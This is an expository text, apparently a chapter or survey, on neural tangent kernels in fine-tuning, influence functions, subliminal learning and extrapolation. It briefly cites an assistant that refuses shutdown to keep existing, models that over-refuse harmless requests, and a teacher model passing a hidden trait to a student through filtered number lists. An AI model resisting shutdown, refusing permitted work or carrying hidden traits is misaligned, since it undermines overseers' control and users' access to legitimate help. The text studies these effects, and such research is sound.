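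"A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning" defines fine-tuning as showing kernel behaviour if the outputs change roughly in proportion to the parameter changes and the gradients stay close to their pretrained values. Its theorem shows that this happens as the model gets wider, provided the task is natural, meaning that with a suitable prompt the pretrained model's errors shrink to zero with increasing width, before any fine-tuning. As in lazy training, a model that is already nearly right needs only small changes to its parameters.

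The kernel reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance on 12 of the 14 tasks. On eight of those, fine-tuning also showed kernel behaviour. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for some of the tasks, with 64 examples per class and plain SGD.

| Task | Fine-tuning | Pretrained kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (MR) | 85.6 | 86.4 |
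| Topic of news articles (AG News) | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 68.7 | 60.4 |
| The same, from another collection (SNLI) | 77.3 | 65.5 |
| Type of question (TREC) | 93.2 | 77.8 |

Malladi and colleagues attribute the failures to prompts that don't turn the task into natural text. The prompt for classifying questions by type contained only a blank and a colon. For sentence pairs, the model had to put "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" between the two sentences, and "Maybe" often made the result ungrammatical. Prompts also matter in the successful cases. When they left out the prompt and trained a new classifier on top of the model, the gap between kernel and fine-tuning grew to as much as 16 percentage points on tasks where it had been 3.

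Their explanation doesn't cover every result. The pretrained model did much better than chance on MNLI and SNLI before any fine-tuning, yet the kernel did badly on those tasks. On two other sentence-pair tasks, the model started close to chance and the kernel did fairly well. They call this a deeper mystery.

The criteria for kernel behaviour were also lenient. Malladi and colleagues counted the outputs as changing in proportion if the linear approximation recovered half of the improvement from fine-tuning. They counted the gradients as fixed if the kernel's entries changed on average by less than twice their size, so a kernel whose entries had all doubled would have passed. They chose these thresholds by hand and advise readers to look at the underlying numbers. The results are stronger evidence that pretrained gradients are good features than that fine-tuning leaves the gradients unchanged.

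Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, needs a different kernel. Early in training, its steps depend mainly on the sign of each gradient entry, so the kernel compares the query's gradient with the signs of the training example's gradient entries. The theory covers only this early stage.

### Why a pretrained kernel works better than a random one

A wide network with random starting weights also has a fixed kernel, but its similarity reflects the architecture and the raw input. Before training, "wonderful" and "superb" have unrelated random activations, so this kernel can't extend a label from "a wonderful film" to "a superb movie" based on what the words mean. Training the network to predict words in billions of sentences gives the two words similar activations because they occur in similar contexts. Fine-tuning can then keep the kernel fixed, since the network has already learned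 its features.

The proof that fixed kernels learn parity slowly also applies to pretrained kernels, but it averages over all possible rules equally. The tasks people care about are far from an even sample of these rules, because they tend to depend on distinctions, such as praise versus blame, that also help predict the next word. We expect a pretrained kernel to have little advantage on an arbitrary rule, such as whether the third and eleventh letters of a review come from the same half of the alphabet.

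Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, later tried to make fine-tuning more nearly linear by adding a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w - w_0\|^2$ for moving the parameters $w$ away from their pretrained values $w_0$. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with LoRA, which trains a small pair of matrices alongside each chosen weight matrix and leaves the original weights unchanged. They compared the fine-tuned model's outputs with those of the linear approximation.

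| Task | Penalty $\lambda$ | Movement of the parameters | Gap to the linear model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality (CoLA) | 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7 |
| Grammaticality (CoLA) | 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 79.6 |
| Grammaticality (CoLA) | 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 0.5 | 0.70 | 3.33 | 93.0 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2 |

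A moderately strong penalty brought the model closer to its linear approximation with almost no loss of accuracy. But on SST-2, a weak penalty widened the gap between the model and its approximation, even though the parameters moved much less. How far the parameters move from their starting values is therefore an imperfect guide to whether the kernel view holds.

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also tried to predict fine-tuning results from the pretrained kernel, which they computed on only 32 examples. They divided its largest eigenvalue by its smallest, after adding a small constant to both. A large ratio means some patterns take much longer to learn than others. When they trained the same layers on four different datasets, a lower ratio always went with higher accuracy. The ratio was much less useful for choosing which layers to train on one dataset. For IMDb film reviews, it ranged from about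 10 to 5,899 depending on the layers, while accuracy varied only between 89.49% and 89.56%. Four datasets are too few to tell whether the ratio measures more than how hard each dataset is.

*Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) bases a fine-tuning method on the linear approximation and cites earlier experiments to support that approximation. None of this evidence establishes that the kernel stays fixed during long fine-tuning runs on current models, which are thousands of times larger than RoBERTa-base.

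### What one fine-tuning step does to other answers

The one-step rule from the first section needs no fixed kernel. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, adapted it to models that output probabilities. Suppose we train for one step on the prompt $x$ with answer $y$ and want to know how the log-probabilities of the possible answers to another prompt $x'$ change. In the notation of *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which applies the formula to models that refuse too many harmless requests,

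$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') = -\eta\, \mathcal{A}(x')\, \mathcal{K}(x', x)\, \mathcal{G}(x, y) + O(\eta^2).$$

The three factors have separate jobs:

- $\mathcal{G}$ is the residual at the training example. For ordinary fine-tuning it is the list of current probabilities, minus 1 for the answer $y$.
- $\mathcal{K}$ is the tangent kernel between the two prompts, in its matrix form for models with several outputs.
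- $\mathcal{A}$ turns changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities by subtracting the average change, weighted by the current probabilities at $x'$.

A model chooses among three answers, A, B and C. At the training prompt, their probabilities are 20%, 50% and 30%, and we train the model to answer A. At a second prompt, where B is correct, the probabilities are 10%, 60% and 30%. For simplicity, we assume that each score affects only the score of the same answer, and that the similarity makes $\eta \mathcal{K}$ equal to 0.2. The scores at the second prompt then change by 0.16, $-0.10$ and $-0.06$. The probability of A there rises from 10% to 12.4%, and the probability of B falls from 60% to 57.6%, even though we trained only on the first prompt.

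Ren and Sutherland use this to explain a kind of hallucination in which a fine-tuned model answers one question with phrases or facts from the answer to another. Fine-tuning on correct answers can therefore cause errors on other prompts, if the kernel assigns high similarity to prompts whose answers should differ.

Their other main prediction concerns training that pushes answers down. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of responses, making the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Pushing down one answer raises the score of each other answer in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely of them gains most. The table shows the effect of one fairly large step that pushes down either the least likely answer or the most likely one.

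| Answer | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80.3% | 59.5% |
| B | 20% | 13.9% | 28.0% |
| C | 9% | 5.6% | 11.3% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Lowering the probability of D, which was already unlikely, also lowers the probabilities of B and C. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect and use it to explain why long DPO training can make even the preferred responses less likely. If the preferred and rejected answers to a prompt were each one word long, raising the probability of the preferred answer would cancel the side effects of lowering the other. Longer responses soon diverge, and the probability of each later word depends on the words before it, so the cancellation is incomplete.

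*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images as well as text, likewise traces the squeezing effect to rejected responses to which the model already assigns low probability. DPO takes smaller steps on pairs containing such responses, but often not small enough. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the decomposition to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that generates new training responses at every iteration. The paper also derives a score for finding harmful words in those responses before the update.

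Predicting more than one step requires knowing how $\mathcal{K}$ changes. Ren and Sutherland make a weaker assumption than a fixed kernel. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), they checked only that the relative influence of one example on other inputs stays roughly stable during fine-tuning. That is enough to predict which answers will change most, but not by how much. $\mathcal{K}$ also covers only a single next word, while a response has many, so *Discern Truth from Falsehood* analyses only the first word.

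### From the tangent kernel to influence

A step on one example says little about pretraining, in which billions of other examples teach overlapping lessons. Influence functions try to take the others into account. They estimate how an output $f$ would change if we gave slightly more weight to one training example $z$ and let training settle again:

$$I_f(z) = -\nabla_w f \cdot H^{-1}\, \nabla_w L(z).$$

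$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss, which describes the loss's curvature. Replacing $H$ with the identity matrix leaves a dot product of gradients, which equals the tangent kernel times the residual.

The inverse curvature gives less weight to directions in parameter space that many other examples already constrain. Suppose a network has two parameters, with curvature 100 along the first and 1 along the second, and the query's gradient is $(1, 1)$. An example with gradient $(3, 0)$ has a dot product of 3 with the query, and one with gradient $(0, 1)$ has a dot product of 1. After division by the curvature, the scores are 0.03 and 1, so the order reverses. The first example scores low because the network would have learned nearly the same thing from the other examples without it.

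In a linear model trained with the squared loss and a penalty of strength $\lambda$, this connects directly to kernel regression. The influence of example $i$ on the output is minus its residual times the $i$-th entry of

$$K(x, X)\,\big(K(X, X) + \lambda I\big)^{-1},$$

which is the same row of numbers that multiplies the labels in kernel regression. The tangent kernel alone describes the next training step, while influence describes where training ends up. Path-kernel attribution differs from both, because it divides up the change that actually happened.

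Large networks don't meet the assumptions behind the formula, because developers stop training before it reaches a minimum and many different parameter settings may fit equally well. Grosse and colleagues therefore estimate a more modest quantity, the effect of adding an example while a penalty keeps the parameters and outputs close to their current values. They approximate the curvature with EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately. On a model with 810 million parameters, the resulting scores agreed with this quantity better than gradient dot products did. The sequences with the largest dot products had no noticeable relationship to the query. So the unadjusted tangent kernel at the end of pretraining seems to be a poor guide to which training examples a language model's behavior came from.

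### Shared words and shared themes

Grosse and colleagues (2023) applied the method to four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters and searched at least 10 million training sequences for most queries. Their largest model was well behind the best models of that year, but the work remains the main evidence on how these similarities change with model size.

One query came from a conversation in which an AI assistant declines to be shut down, saying it would like to continue existing and learning. For the smallest model, the 20 most influential sequences all shared short strings of words, such as "continue" and "existing", with the query but otherwise had little to do with it. One discussed Anglican bishops in colonial America. For the largest model, the top sequences shared few words with the query but had a related theme. The first was a passage from a novel in which the computer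 Hal asks its crew to stay.

Other queries gave similar results:

| Query | 810 million parameters | 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| A sum about selling hair clips | A legal text about clips in a lift accident | Worked mathematical problems |
| A search program with uninformative variable names | Text that repeats the letters A, B and C | A search program in another programming language |
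| A joke biography of a prime minister | Text that mentions a band named in the joke | Political satire and fake news |

They also translated two queries into Korean and Turkish. English sequences that strongly influenced the English queries had almost no influence on the translations in the smallest model, but their influence on the translations grew with model size. This pattern is harder to attribute to a selective reading of examples, because the sequences stayed the same and only the language of the query changed.

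When the calculation included only the middle third of the layers, the top sequences tended to be related to the query by theme, whereas with only the lower or upper third they tended to share words with it. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) also finds that middle attention layers often give more reliable influence estimates than the first layers.

In larger models, a training sequence had a noticeable influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion. When the order was reversed, influence fell to nearly zero. A sentence that names George Washington and then calls him the first president should therefore have little influence on how a model completes "The first president of the United States was". People take both orders to express the same fact, but predicting the name and predicting the description produce different gradients.

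The influence on a typical answer was spread across many training sequences. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. For famous quotations, however, the most influential sequences contained the quotation itself.

The findings of Grosse and colleagues call for caution. They judged themes by reading the most influential sequences for queries they had chosen. They set aside sequences whose influence came from only a few words, because these often looked irrelevant, but it is unclear whether this removed errors or real effects. They also left out the attention layers. Their method considers only parameters close to the trained ones, so they expect it to miss large reorganisations of a network during training.

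### Checks by retraining

The direct way to test an influence score is to change the training data and train again. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) describes a common procedure for GPT-2 that uses 100 training runs, each on a random half of the data. The sum of the influence scores of the examples in each half is used to predict that run's loss on a test passage. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of the runs by loss measures the quality of the scores, with 1 for perfect agreement.

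*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports such a test on Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. The paper's method, which avoids computing the curvature, scored only 0.11 after a wide search for good settings, lower than both EK-FAC and plain gradient similarity.

A high correlation doesn't show what makes the influential examples relevant. To test this, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical construction or fact. When only the model trained with those sentences learned the construction or fact, they checked whether they could identify the sentences from their influence scores. To focus on the construction or fact itself, they compared each sentence's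 influence on a correct example, such as "There are few cars", with its influence on an incorrect one, such as "There are all cars".

The influential sentences were relevant on average but did not always contain the property, and how often they did varied with the property, model size and method. Sindlinger and colleagues also review earlier studies of factual knowledge, which had mixed results. In one of them, on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, documents that supported a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. In another, a standard search method based on shared words found supporting passages better than influence scores did.

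The scores in these results may still be right, because a model can learn a construction partly from related ones. Misra and Mahowald (2024) removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" from the training data, and models still learned to handle them, apparently from similar constructions. The most influential sentence may then be one that a person wouldn't have picked. But Oba and colleagues (2024) found that models failed to generalise from indirect evidence, so this explanation has to be checked case by case.

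Retraining without an example may also not be the right standard for measuring its influence, because two runs on the same data can differ by more than the effect of one sentence. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) therefore interprets influence as the trained model's response to giving a sentence more weight, not as a prediction of the effect of retraining without it.

### Traits carried by lists of numbers

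Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found a similarity that no reader of the training data would notice. They gave one copy of a language model, the teacher, a trait such as a fondness for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that might refer to the trait, then fine-tuned another copy of the original model, the student, on the lists. The student became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that the numbers don't carry a hidden meaning that any model could pick up.

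The tangent kernel explains why a shared starting point matters. Suppose the teacher takes one small step on a question $q$ about animals, where its output is too low by $r$. This changes its output at every other input $x_j$, including prompts for numbers, by $\eta\, r\, K(x_j, q)$. The student starts from the same parameters and takes one step to imitate the teacher's new outputs at these inputs. By the same rule, its output at $q$ changes by

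$$\eta^2\, r \sum_j K(x_j, q)^2.$$

The similarity is squared because it enters twice, once when the teacher's training affects its outputs on the numbers and once when the student's training on the numbers affects its answer to the question. Negative similarities therefore help as much as positive ones. If each of 10,000 inputs has a similarity of either 0.01 or $-0.01$ to the question, the squares add up to 1. If the question's similarity to itself is also 1, the student gains as much from these inputs as it would from imitating the teacher once on the question itself.

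If the student starts from different parameters, each square becomes a product of two different networks' similarities. When the two similarities' signs are unrelated, the 10,000 products mostly cancel and add up to about 0.01, a hundredth as much.

Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version for one small step. Let $\Delta_T$ be the teacher's change in parameters and $g_j$ the shared starting gradient at $x_j$. Under the squared loss, the student's change is $\Delta_S = \eta \sum_j (g_j \cdot \Delta_T)\, g_j$, so

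$$\Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \eta \sum_j (g_j \cdot \Delta_T)^2 \ge 0.$$

To first order, the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the inputs. Because the teacher moved downhill on its own loss, the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged.

The theorem guarantees the direction of the effect but not its size, which depends on how similar the inputs are to what the teacher learned. It covers only a single step in which the student trains on the teacher's exact outputs. In the experiments, the student took many steps and trained only on lists sampled from those outputs, and the argument holds for such samples on average. Filtering the lists by content does little to prevent the effect, because the teacher's small parameter changes carry the signal by shifting the probabilities of ordinary numbers.

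## What networks do far from their training examples

In the experiment with owls and number lists, fine-tuning on one kind of text changed a model's answers to a very different kind of question. So an input can look nothing like the training data and still be close to it under the network's kernel. But Domingos expects networks to do badly on inputs far from their training data, as kernel estimators often do. Whether he is right depends on how a network's kernel behaves for such inputs.

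### Between the examples and beyond them

Interpolation means filling gaps between training examples, and extrapolation means going beyond their range. With one input coordinate, the difference is easy to see. The first section fitted two kernels to the inputs 0 and 2, with labels 1 and 3. The table adds a third, the NTK of a very wide ReLU network with one hidden layer and biases. (Each bias acts as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1.)

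| Query | Gaussian kernel | Kernel $1 + xx'$ | Very wide ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.48 | 1.5 | 1.40 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 5 | 4.98 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 11 | 11.02 |
| −4 | 0.00 | −3 | 0.32 |
| −10 | 0.00 | −9 | 0.35 |

At 0.5, between the examples, the three predictions differ by only about 0.1, but beyond the examples they have little in common. The ReLU network continues the straight line almost perfectly to the right, but to the left it levels off at about a third. If the true rule is $1 + x$, the network extrapolates well on the right and badly on the left.

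The range of the data is harder to define when inputs have many coordinates. Fewer than 785 images of 784 pixels each don't enclose a volume, so a new image almost certainly lies outside the region they span, even if it looks ordinary. Theorists therefore tend to study inputs that are outside the range by any definition, such as very large ones.

### Why wide ReLU networks become linear

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that a very wide ReLU network with one hidden layer becomes linear along every ray from the origin. They assume the squared loss and the infinite-width limit, in which the kernel stays fixed. Let $v$ be a direction and $t$ the distance from the origin. As $t$ grows,

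$$\frac{f((t + h)v) - f(tv)}{h} \to \beta_v \quad \text{for any } h > 0,$$

where the slope $\beta_v$ depends on the direction and the training data. The gap between the two sides shrinks at least as fast as $1/t$.

The proof works by counting the places where the function can bend. In this limit, the trained function is a weighted sum of the network's starting gradients. Along a ray, each gradient is a straight line except at the point where its unit switches on or off. If the initial weights and biases are standard normal, the share of units that switch beyond distance $t$ is $\arctan(1/t)/\pi$, which is about 3% at a distance of 10 and 0.3% at 100. The function therefore has few bends left far out, and its slope settles. In the table, the ReLU network's average slope is 0.99 between 2 and 4 and 1.01 between 4 and 10, and it approaches 1.015.

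Any ReLU network must eventually become linear along a ray, because it has a finite number of units and each can switch only a limited number of times. The last bend could still be very far from the data. The theorem gives a rate at which the network approaches linearity, and the experiments suggest that it becomes nearly linear close to the training data. When Xu and colleagues fitted straight lines to the predictions of trained networks just outside the training range, $R^2$ was always above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. This held across various depths, widths, learning rates and batch sizes, so the pattern seems to extend well beyond the networks that the theorem covers.

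Without biases, units switch on or off only at the origin as the input moves along a ray from it, so the function is exactly linear along every such ray. The earlier example of a wide network without biases had two training points on the unit circle, with label $+1$ at 0° and $-1$ at 90°. Its output at 30° was 0.39, so at distance 10 in the same direction its output is about 3.9. The output grows tenfold although the query moves from 0.5 to 9.1 units away from the positive example and from 1 to 9.5 units away from the negative one, whereas a kernel that faded with distance would have taken the output towards zero.

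### Examples far from the origin

The origin matters for such a network because its kernel depends on the angle between two inputs, measured at the origin. Extrapolating from data near the origin to a distant query is therefore a different problem from extrapolating from distant data to a query near the origin. Kim (2025) studies the second problem in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*. According to his theorem, the network's function becomes quadratic near the origin as all the training inputs move off to infinity in one direction.

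A single training example is enough to see the bend. Suppose a very wide network with biases trains on one large input $t$ with label $t$. As $t$ grows, the kernel formula gives the following function near the origin:

$$f(x) = \frac{1 + \pi x + 2x \arctan x}{2\pi} \approx 0.16 + 0.50x + 0.32x^2.$$

The function bends here because most units switch close to the origin. Kim's theorem also states that all derivatives beyond the second vanish, but in this example the fourth derivative at zero is $-8/\pi$. The quadratic approximates the function well only close to the origin. At $x = 2$ the quadratic is 2.43, while the function is 1.86.

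Kim's result doesn't conflict with linear extrapolation, since the query is in a different place. It should rarely matter in practice, because people usually centre their inputs before training, which puts the origin in the middle of the data.

### Which patterns a ReLU network extends correctly

A network that becomes linear along rays can't match a target that keeps curving. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, ReLU networks failed to extrapolate quadratic functions, cosines and square roots. They extrapolated linear targets well under many settings. With suitable settings, they also extrapolated the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates, which has corners but is linear along every ray from the origin.

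Even for a linear target, the training examples must cover enough directions. The labels on the circle fit the rule $x_1 - x_2$, but the network trained on two points doesn't extend that rule correctly. If we add the two opposite points, labeled $-1$ at 180° and $+1$ at 270°, the outputs at distance 10 are as follows.

| Direction of the query | Two examples | Four examples | Rule $x_1 - x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
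| 30° | 3.9 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 135° | −8.4 | −14.1 | −14.1 |
| 180° | −1.9 | −10 | −10 |

The four examples make the network exact everywhere. The formula for the kernel explains why, since

$$k(\theta) - k(180° - \theta) = 2\cos\theta.$$

An example and its opposite have opposite labels and so receive opposite weights. Their joint contribution is the difference on the left, which is twice the ordinary dot product because the nonlinear part of the kernel cancels. Xu and colleagues prove more generally that $d$ perpendicular inputs and their opposites are enough to learn a linear function of $d$ coordinates exactly. Training data isn't chosen this way in practice, so they also prove that if the training distribution covers a connected region with points in every direction from the origin, the network converges to the linear target as the number of examples grows.

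They tested this condition by fixing one coordinate of the data at a constant, or by restricting some coordinates to negative values. In both cases, the extrapolation error was much larger than with data in all directions. They connect this to spurious correlations. If a collection of photographs shows camels only in deserts, some combinations of features are missing, and the network's behaviour on those combinations depends on its kernel.

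Changing a network's nonlinearity changes which targets it can extrapolate. Networks with tanh units extrapolated a tanh target well if the training range was wide enough, but they failed on other targets. Networks whose units square their input extrapolated a quadratic target when they had two layers of weights but failed when they had four, because each additional layer squares again and the output becomes a polynomial of much higher degree.

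### When the architecture supplies the nonlinear step

Some graph neural networks solve nonlinear problems on graphs much larger than any in their training data, which at first seems to contradict these results. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, and the network computes a state for each node. It applies the same small ReLU network to each of the node's neighbours and combines the outputs, usually by adding them.

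Xu and colleagues explain this by looking at what the small network has to learn. In the problem of finding shortest paths, a standard algorithm repeatedly updates its estimate $d(u)$ of the distance to node $u$ by

$$d(u) = \min_{v} \big[ d(v) + w(v, u) \big],$$

where $v$ ranges over the neighbours of $u$ and $w(v, u)$ is the length of the edge between them. If a node has neighbours at distances 3 and 5, joined to it by edges of length 4 and 1, the candidates are 7 and 6 and the answer is 6.

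If the architecture itself takes the minimum, the small network only needs to learn addition, which is linear and extends to edges of any length. If the architecture instead adds up the neighbours' contributions, the small network must produce two numbers that sum to 6. That requires a nonlinear function, which the network won't extend correctly.

In the experiments, networks that took the minimum did well on graphs with unfamiliar sizes, structures and edge lengths, while networks that used sums did not. The choice mattered much less on graphs like those in training, where a ReLU network can approximate the nonlinear function. The results were similar for finding the largest number of edges at any node, where taking the maximum helps.

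The training graphs still had to be varied enough. When the task was to find the largest number of edges at any node, training on cycles, where every node has exactly two edges, led to larger errors than training on trees or general graphs. When the task was to find shortest paths, the error was lowest when the training graphs had an intermediate number of edges.

Changing the input can have the same benefit as changing the architecture. Xu and colleagues also trained networks to predict how objects move under gravity. The networks extrapolated poorly to unfamiliar masses and distances when they received raw positions. They did better when each edge included the gravitational term for its two objects, which is the mass times the displacement divided by the cube of the distance. This term adds no new information, but it leaves the small network only linear functions to learn. In all these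 cases, the designer supplied the nonlinear part of the rule, which the network could not learn to extend from the training data.

### Reverting to a constant guess

In experiments on images and text, however, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) report in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that the predictions of deep networks tend to approach a single constant as inputs become less familiar. This constant is often close to the "optimal constant solution", the best answer the network could give without seeing the input. The optimal constant solution is the class frequencies in the training data for a classifier, and the average label for regression with the squared loss.

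They trained convolutional networks on images and DistilBERT, a small language model, on product reviews, using eight datasets and three loss functions. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a separate simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The classifier scores 0.5 if it can't tell the two apart and 1 if it always can. The higher the score, the closer the networks' predictions were to the constant.

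Shrinking outputs can't fully explain how networks behave on less familiar inputs. A classifier could approach equal class frequencies merely because all its scores shrink towards zero. Kang and colleagues tested this explanation with networks that predict both a mean and a standard deviation, and found that the predicted standard deviation rose on less familiar inputs, towards that of the labels as a whole.

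One proposal is that the signal from an unfamiliar input fades on its way through the network. Training makes each layer's weights respond mainly to a few directions, and the features of familiar inputs lie mostly along them. The features of unfamiliar inputs overlap less with these directions, so they shrink from layer to layer until the output depends mostly on the biases.

For example, suppose the training data contain three classes with frequencies of 70%, 20% and 10%, and the final biases alone reproduce those frequencies. A familiar input from the 20% class adds 4 to that class's score, which raises its probability to 93%. An unfamiliar input that produces only a tenth of that signal adds 0.4, which raises the probability to 27%, not far above the base rate.

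Measurements in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 fit this account. As Kang and colleagues rotated digits or added noise to photographs, features in the later layers shrank and a smaller share of them lay along the weights' main directions. Replacing the features in a late layer with zeros gave outputs close to the optimal constant. A larger network trained on ImageNet's everyday photographs behaved similarly on sketches and artistic renditions of the same objects.

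It is less clear why the biases end up near the optimal constant. For a simplified ReLU network with a single bias, Kang and colleagues prove that the bias is proportional to the sum of the labels ($+1$ or $-1$) of the training examples closest to the decision boundary. This bias approximates the optimal constant if those examples have the same proportion of each label as the data overall, but the proof does not guarantee that they do.

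The tangent kernel offers another explanation of why unfamiliar inputs might share a prediction. The derivative of the output with respect to the output bias is 1 for every input. If an input's features are close to zero and the other biases matter little, its similarity to every training example is therefore about 1. Training then moves the output by about the same amount for all such inputs.

There are exceptions. When Kang and colleagues altered digits to fool a classifier, the features grew instead of shrinking and the predictions moved away from the constant. For a network that estimated people's ages from photographs, predictions approached the constant on blurred faces but moved away from it, toward higher ages, on faces with scattered noise pixels, perhaps because the rough texture resembled wrinkles. The test on product reviews is also weaker evidence than the others, because it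 included only reviews that the network had misclassified, and a network tends to be less confident on those anyway.

Reverting to a constant can be useful if the constant is a safe choice. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for choosing each of ten image classes, where a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns -4, and declining to answer earns 0. The expected reward for guessing a class without looking at the image is $0.1 \times 1 - 0.9 \times 4 = -3.5$, so declining is best. As the images became less familiar, the network declined more often. An ordinary classifier almost never declined, and its average reward fell increasingly below that of the reward-predicting network.

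### Length and direction

Changing an input's direction can weaken its signal, so that a network's output reverts to a constant. Making the input longer strengthens whatever signal remains, so the same network's output can also grow linearly. If a ReLU network's hidden layers have no biases, making an input ten times longer makes every activation ten times larger. In the three-class example, the unfamiliar input added only 0.4 to a score. Ten times farther along the same ray, it adds 4, and the probability rises from 27% back to 93%.

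Xu and colleagues let inputs become arbitrarily long, while the theory of Kang and colleagues limits their length. Pixel values have a maximum, so unfamiliar images usually differ from familiar ones in direction much more than in length. Prices, counts and masses have no such limit, so linear growth is the greater concern for them. Many modern networks also use layer normalisation, which rescales their activations to a standard size. This removes most of the effect of length, so the linear theorem does not apply to these networks. Kang and colleagues found much the same fading signal with and without layer normalisation.

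Linear growth makes a classifier more confident with distance. If we read the output of the network on the circle as log-odds, its confidence in the positive class in the 30° direction is 60% at distance 1 and 98% at distance 10, although no training examples lie near the second point.

Bell and colleagues found that the classifier they had rewritten exactly as a kernel machine was highly confident far from its training points. They conclude that its kernel isn't stationary, meaning that the similarity of two inputs depends on where they are as well as on the displacement between them. The high confidence rules out a kernel such as the Gaussian, under which distant examples have no influence, but it doesn't by itself rule out every stationary kernel. For example, $\cos(x - x')$ depends only on displacement and doesn't fade with distance.

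### Filling in shapes

The linear theorem covers only simple networks, and the tendency to revert to a constant has exceptions. Courtois and colleagues asked whether a network that solves a task almost perfectly has learned a rule that works outside its training range.

They gave a network the outline of a shape and trained it to return the filled shape. A simple procedure solves the task, which is to go along each row of pixels and switch between outside and inside at every crossing of the outline. The network was a U-Net, a convolutional network that processes an image at several scales, and it trained on 10,000 shapes. On test shapes from the same generator, the overlap between its output and the correct answer was 99.80%. (Overlap here means the area the two have in common divided by the area that they cover together.)

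The U-Net also completed some intricate shapes that might confuse a person, but on one still more complex shape the overlap fell to 51%. One shape doesn't establish the average error on unfamiliar shapes, but a network that had learned the simple procedure would have filled this one too.

To find out whether a network could learn the procedure at all, Courtois and colleagues reduced the task to one dimension. The input is a row of 128 zeros and ones, and each output is 1 if the number of ones up to that position is odd. They designed a convolutional network that can compute this exactly, using the identity

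$$(u + v) \bmod 2 = \max(0, u - v) + \max(0, v - u)$$

for $u$ and $v$ equal to 0 or 1. They trained it on 10,000 rows with exactly ten ones each, out of more than $10^{14}$ possible rows of that kind.

With at least eight channels, the network learned the exact procedure. On 100,000 rows with 20 ones, twice as many as in any training example, its error was about $10^{-7}$. Two channels are enough to represent the solution, but with fewer than eight, training found it only if the parameters started very close to it. Enlarging the filter in one of the layers also stopped the network from converging.

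A variant with more layers and many more parameters did converge, but to an approximate solution:

| Ones in the test row | Error of the larger network |
|---|---|
| 4 | About $10^{-4}$ |
| 10 (as in training) | About $10^{-3}$ |
| 20 | About $10^{-2}$ |

The larger network approximated reasonably well within its training range but was ten times worse at 20 ones. The tailored network avoided this because its architecture left few other ways to fit the data, much as the minimum did in the graph networks.

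In another task, each row had 64 positions and exactly two ones, and the network had to decide whether the middle position lay between them. There are only 2,016 such rows, and an ordinary three-layer network trained on 1,024 of them classified all 2,016 correctly. Rows at the same ordinary distance from a query can have different labels, so a method that merely looks up the nearest examples can't solve this task. The network's tangent kernel was highest for pairs of rows that shared exactly one of their two ones. To succeed, the network had to fill gaps in a small set of possible rows. With more than two ones, networks trained by plain gradient descent lost their accuracy outside the training set, but training with Adam solved the problem.

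### Unfamiliar digits and units that never train

Guo and colleagues used the tangent kernel to study extrapolation. They trained a network on handwritten digits from 0 to 4, then plotted the tangent features of all ten digits, reduced to two dimensions. The five training digits formed separate clusters, but the digits 5 to 9 remained mixed together, even those that resemble a training digit, as 7 resembles 1.

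Guo and colleagues treat the entanglement as a sign of failed extrapolation. However, training never required the network to distinguish a 6 from an 8, and a two-dimensional plot can hide differences that exist in the full gradient space. A stronger test would be to label a few examples of the new digits and measure how well a classifier using these features separates the rest.

A network trained on all ten handwritten digits recognised seven of the ten printed digits fairly well but did poorly on 6, 7 and 9. Its accuracy tended to be higher on printed digits that were more similar to the handwritten training digits under the tangent kernel, as the kernel view would predict. Letters such as M and A had low similarity to all the digits. The test used only ten printed images per digit, so these results are suggestive at best.

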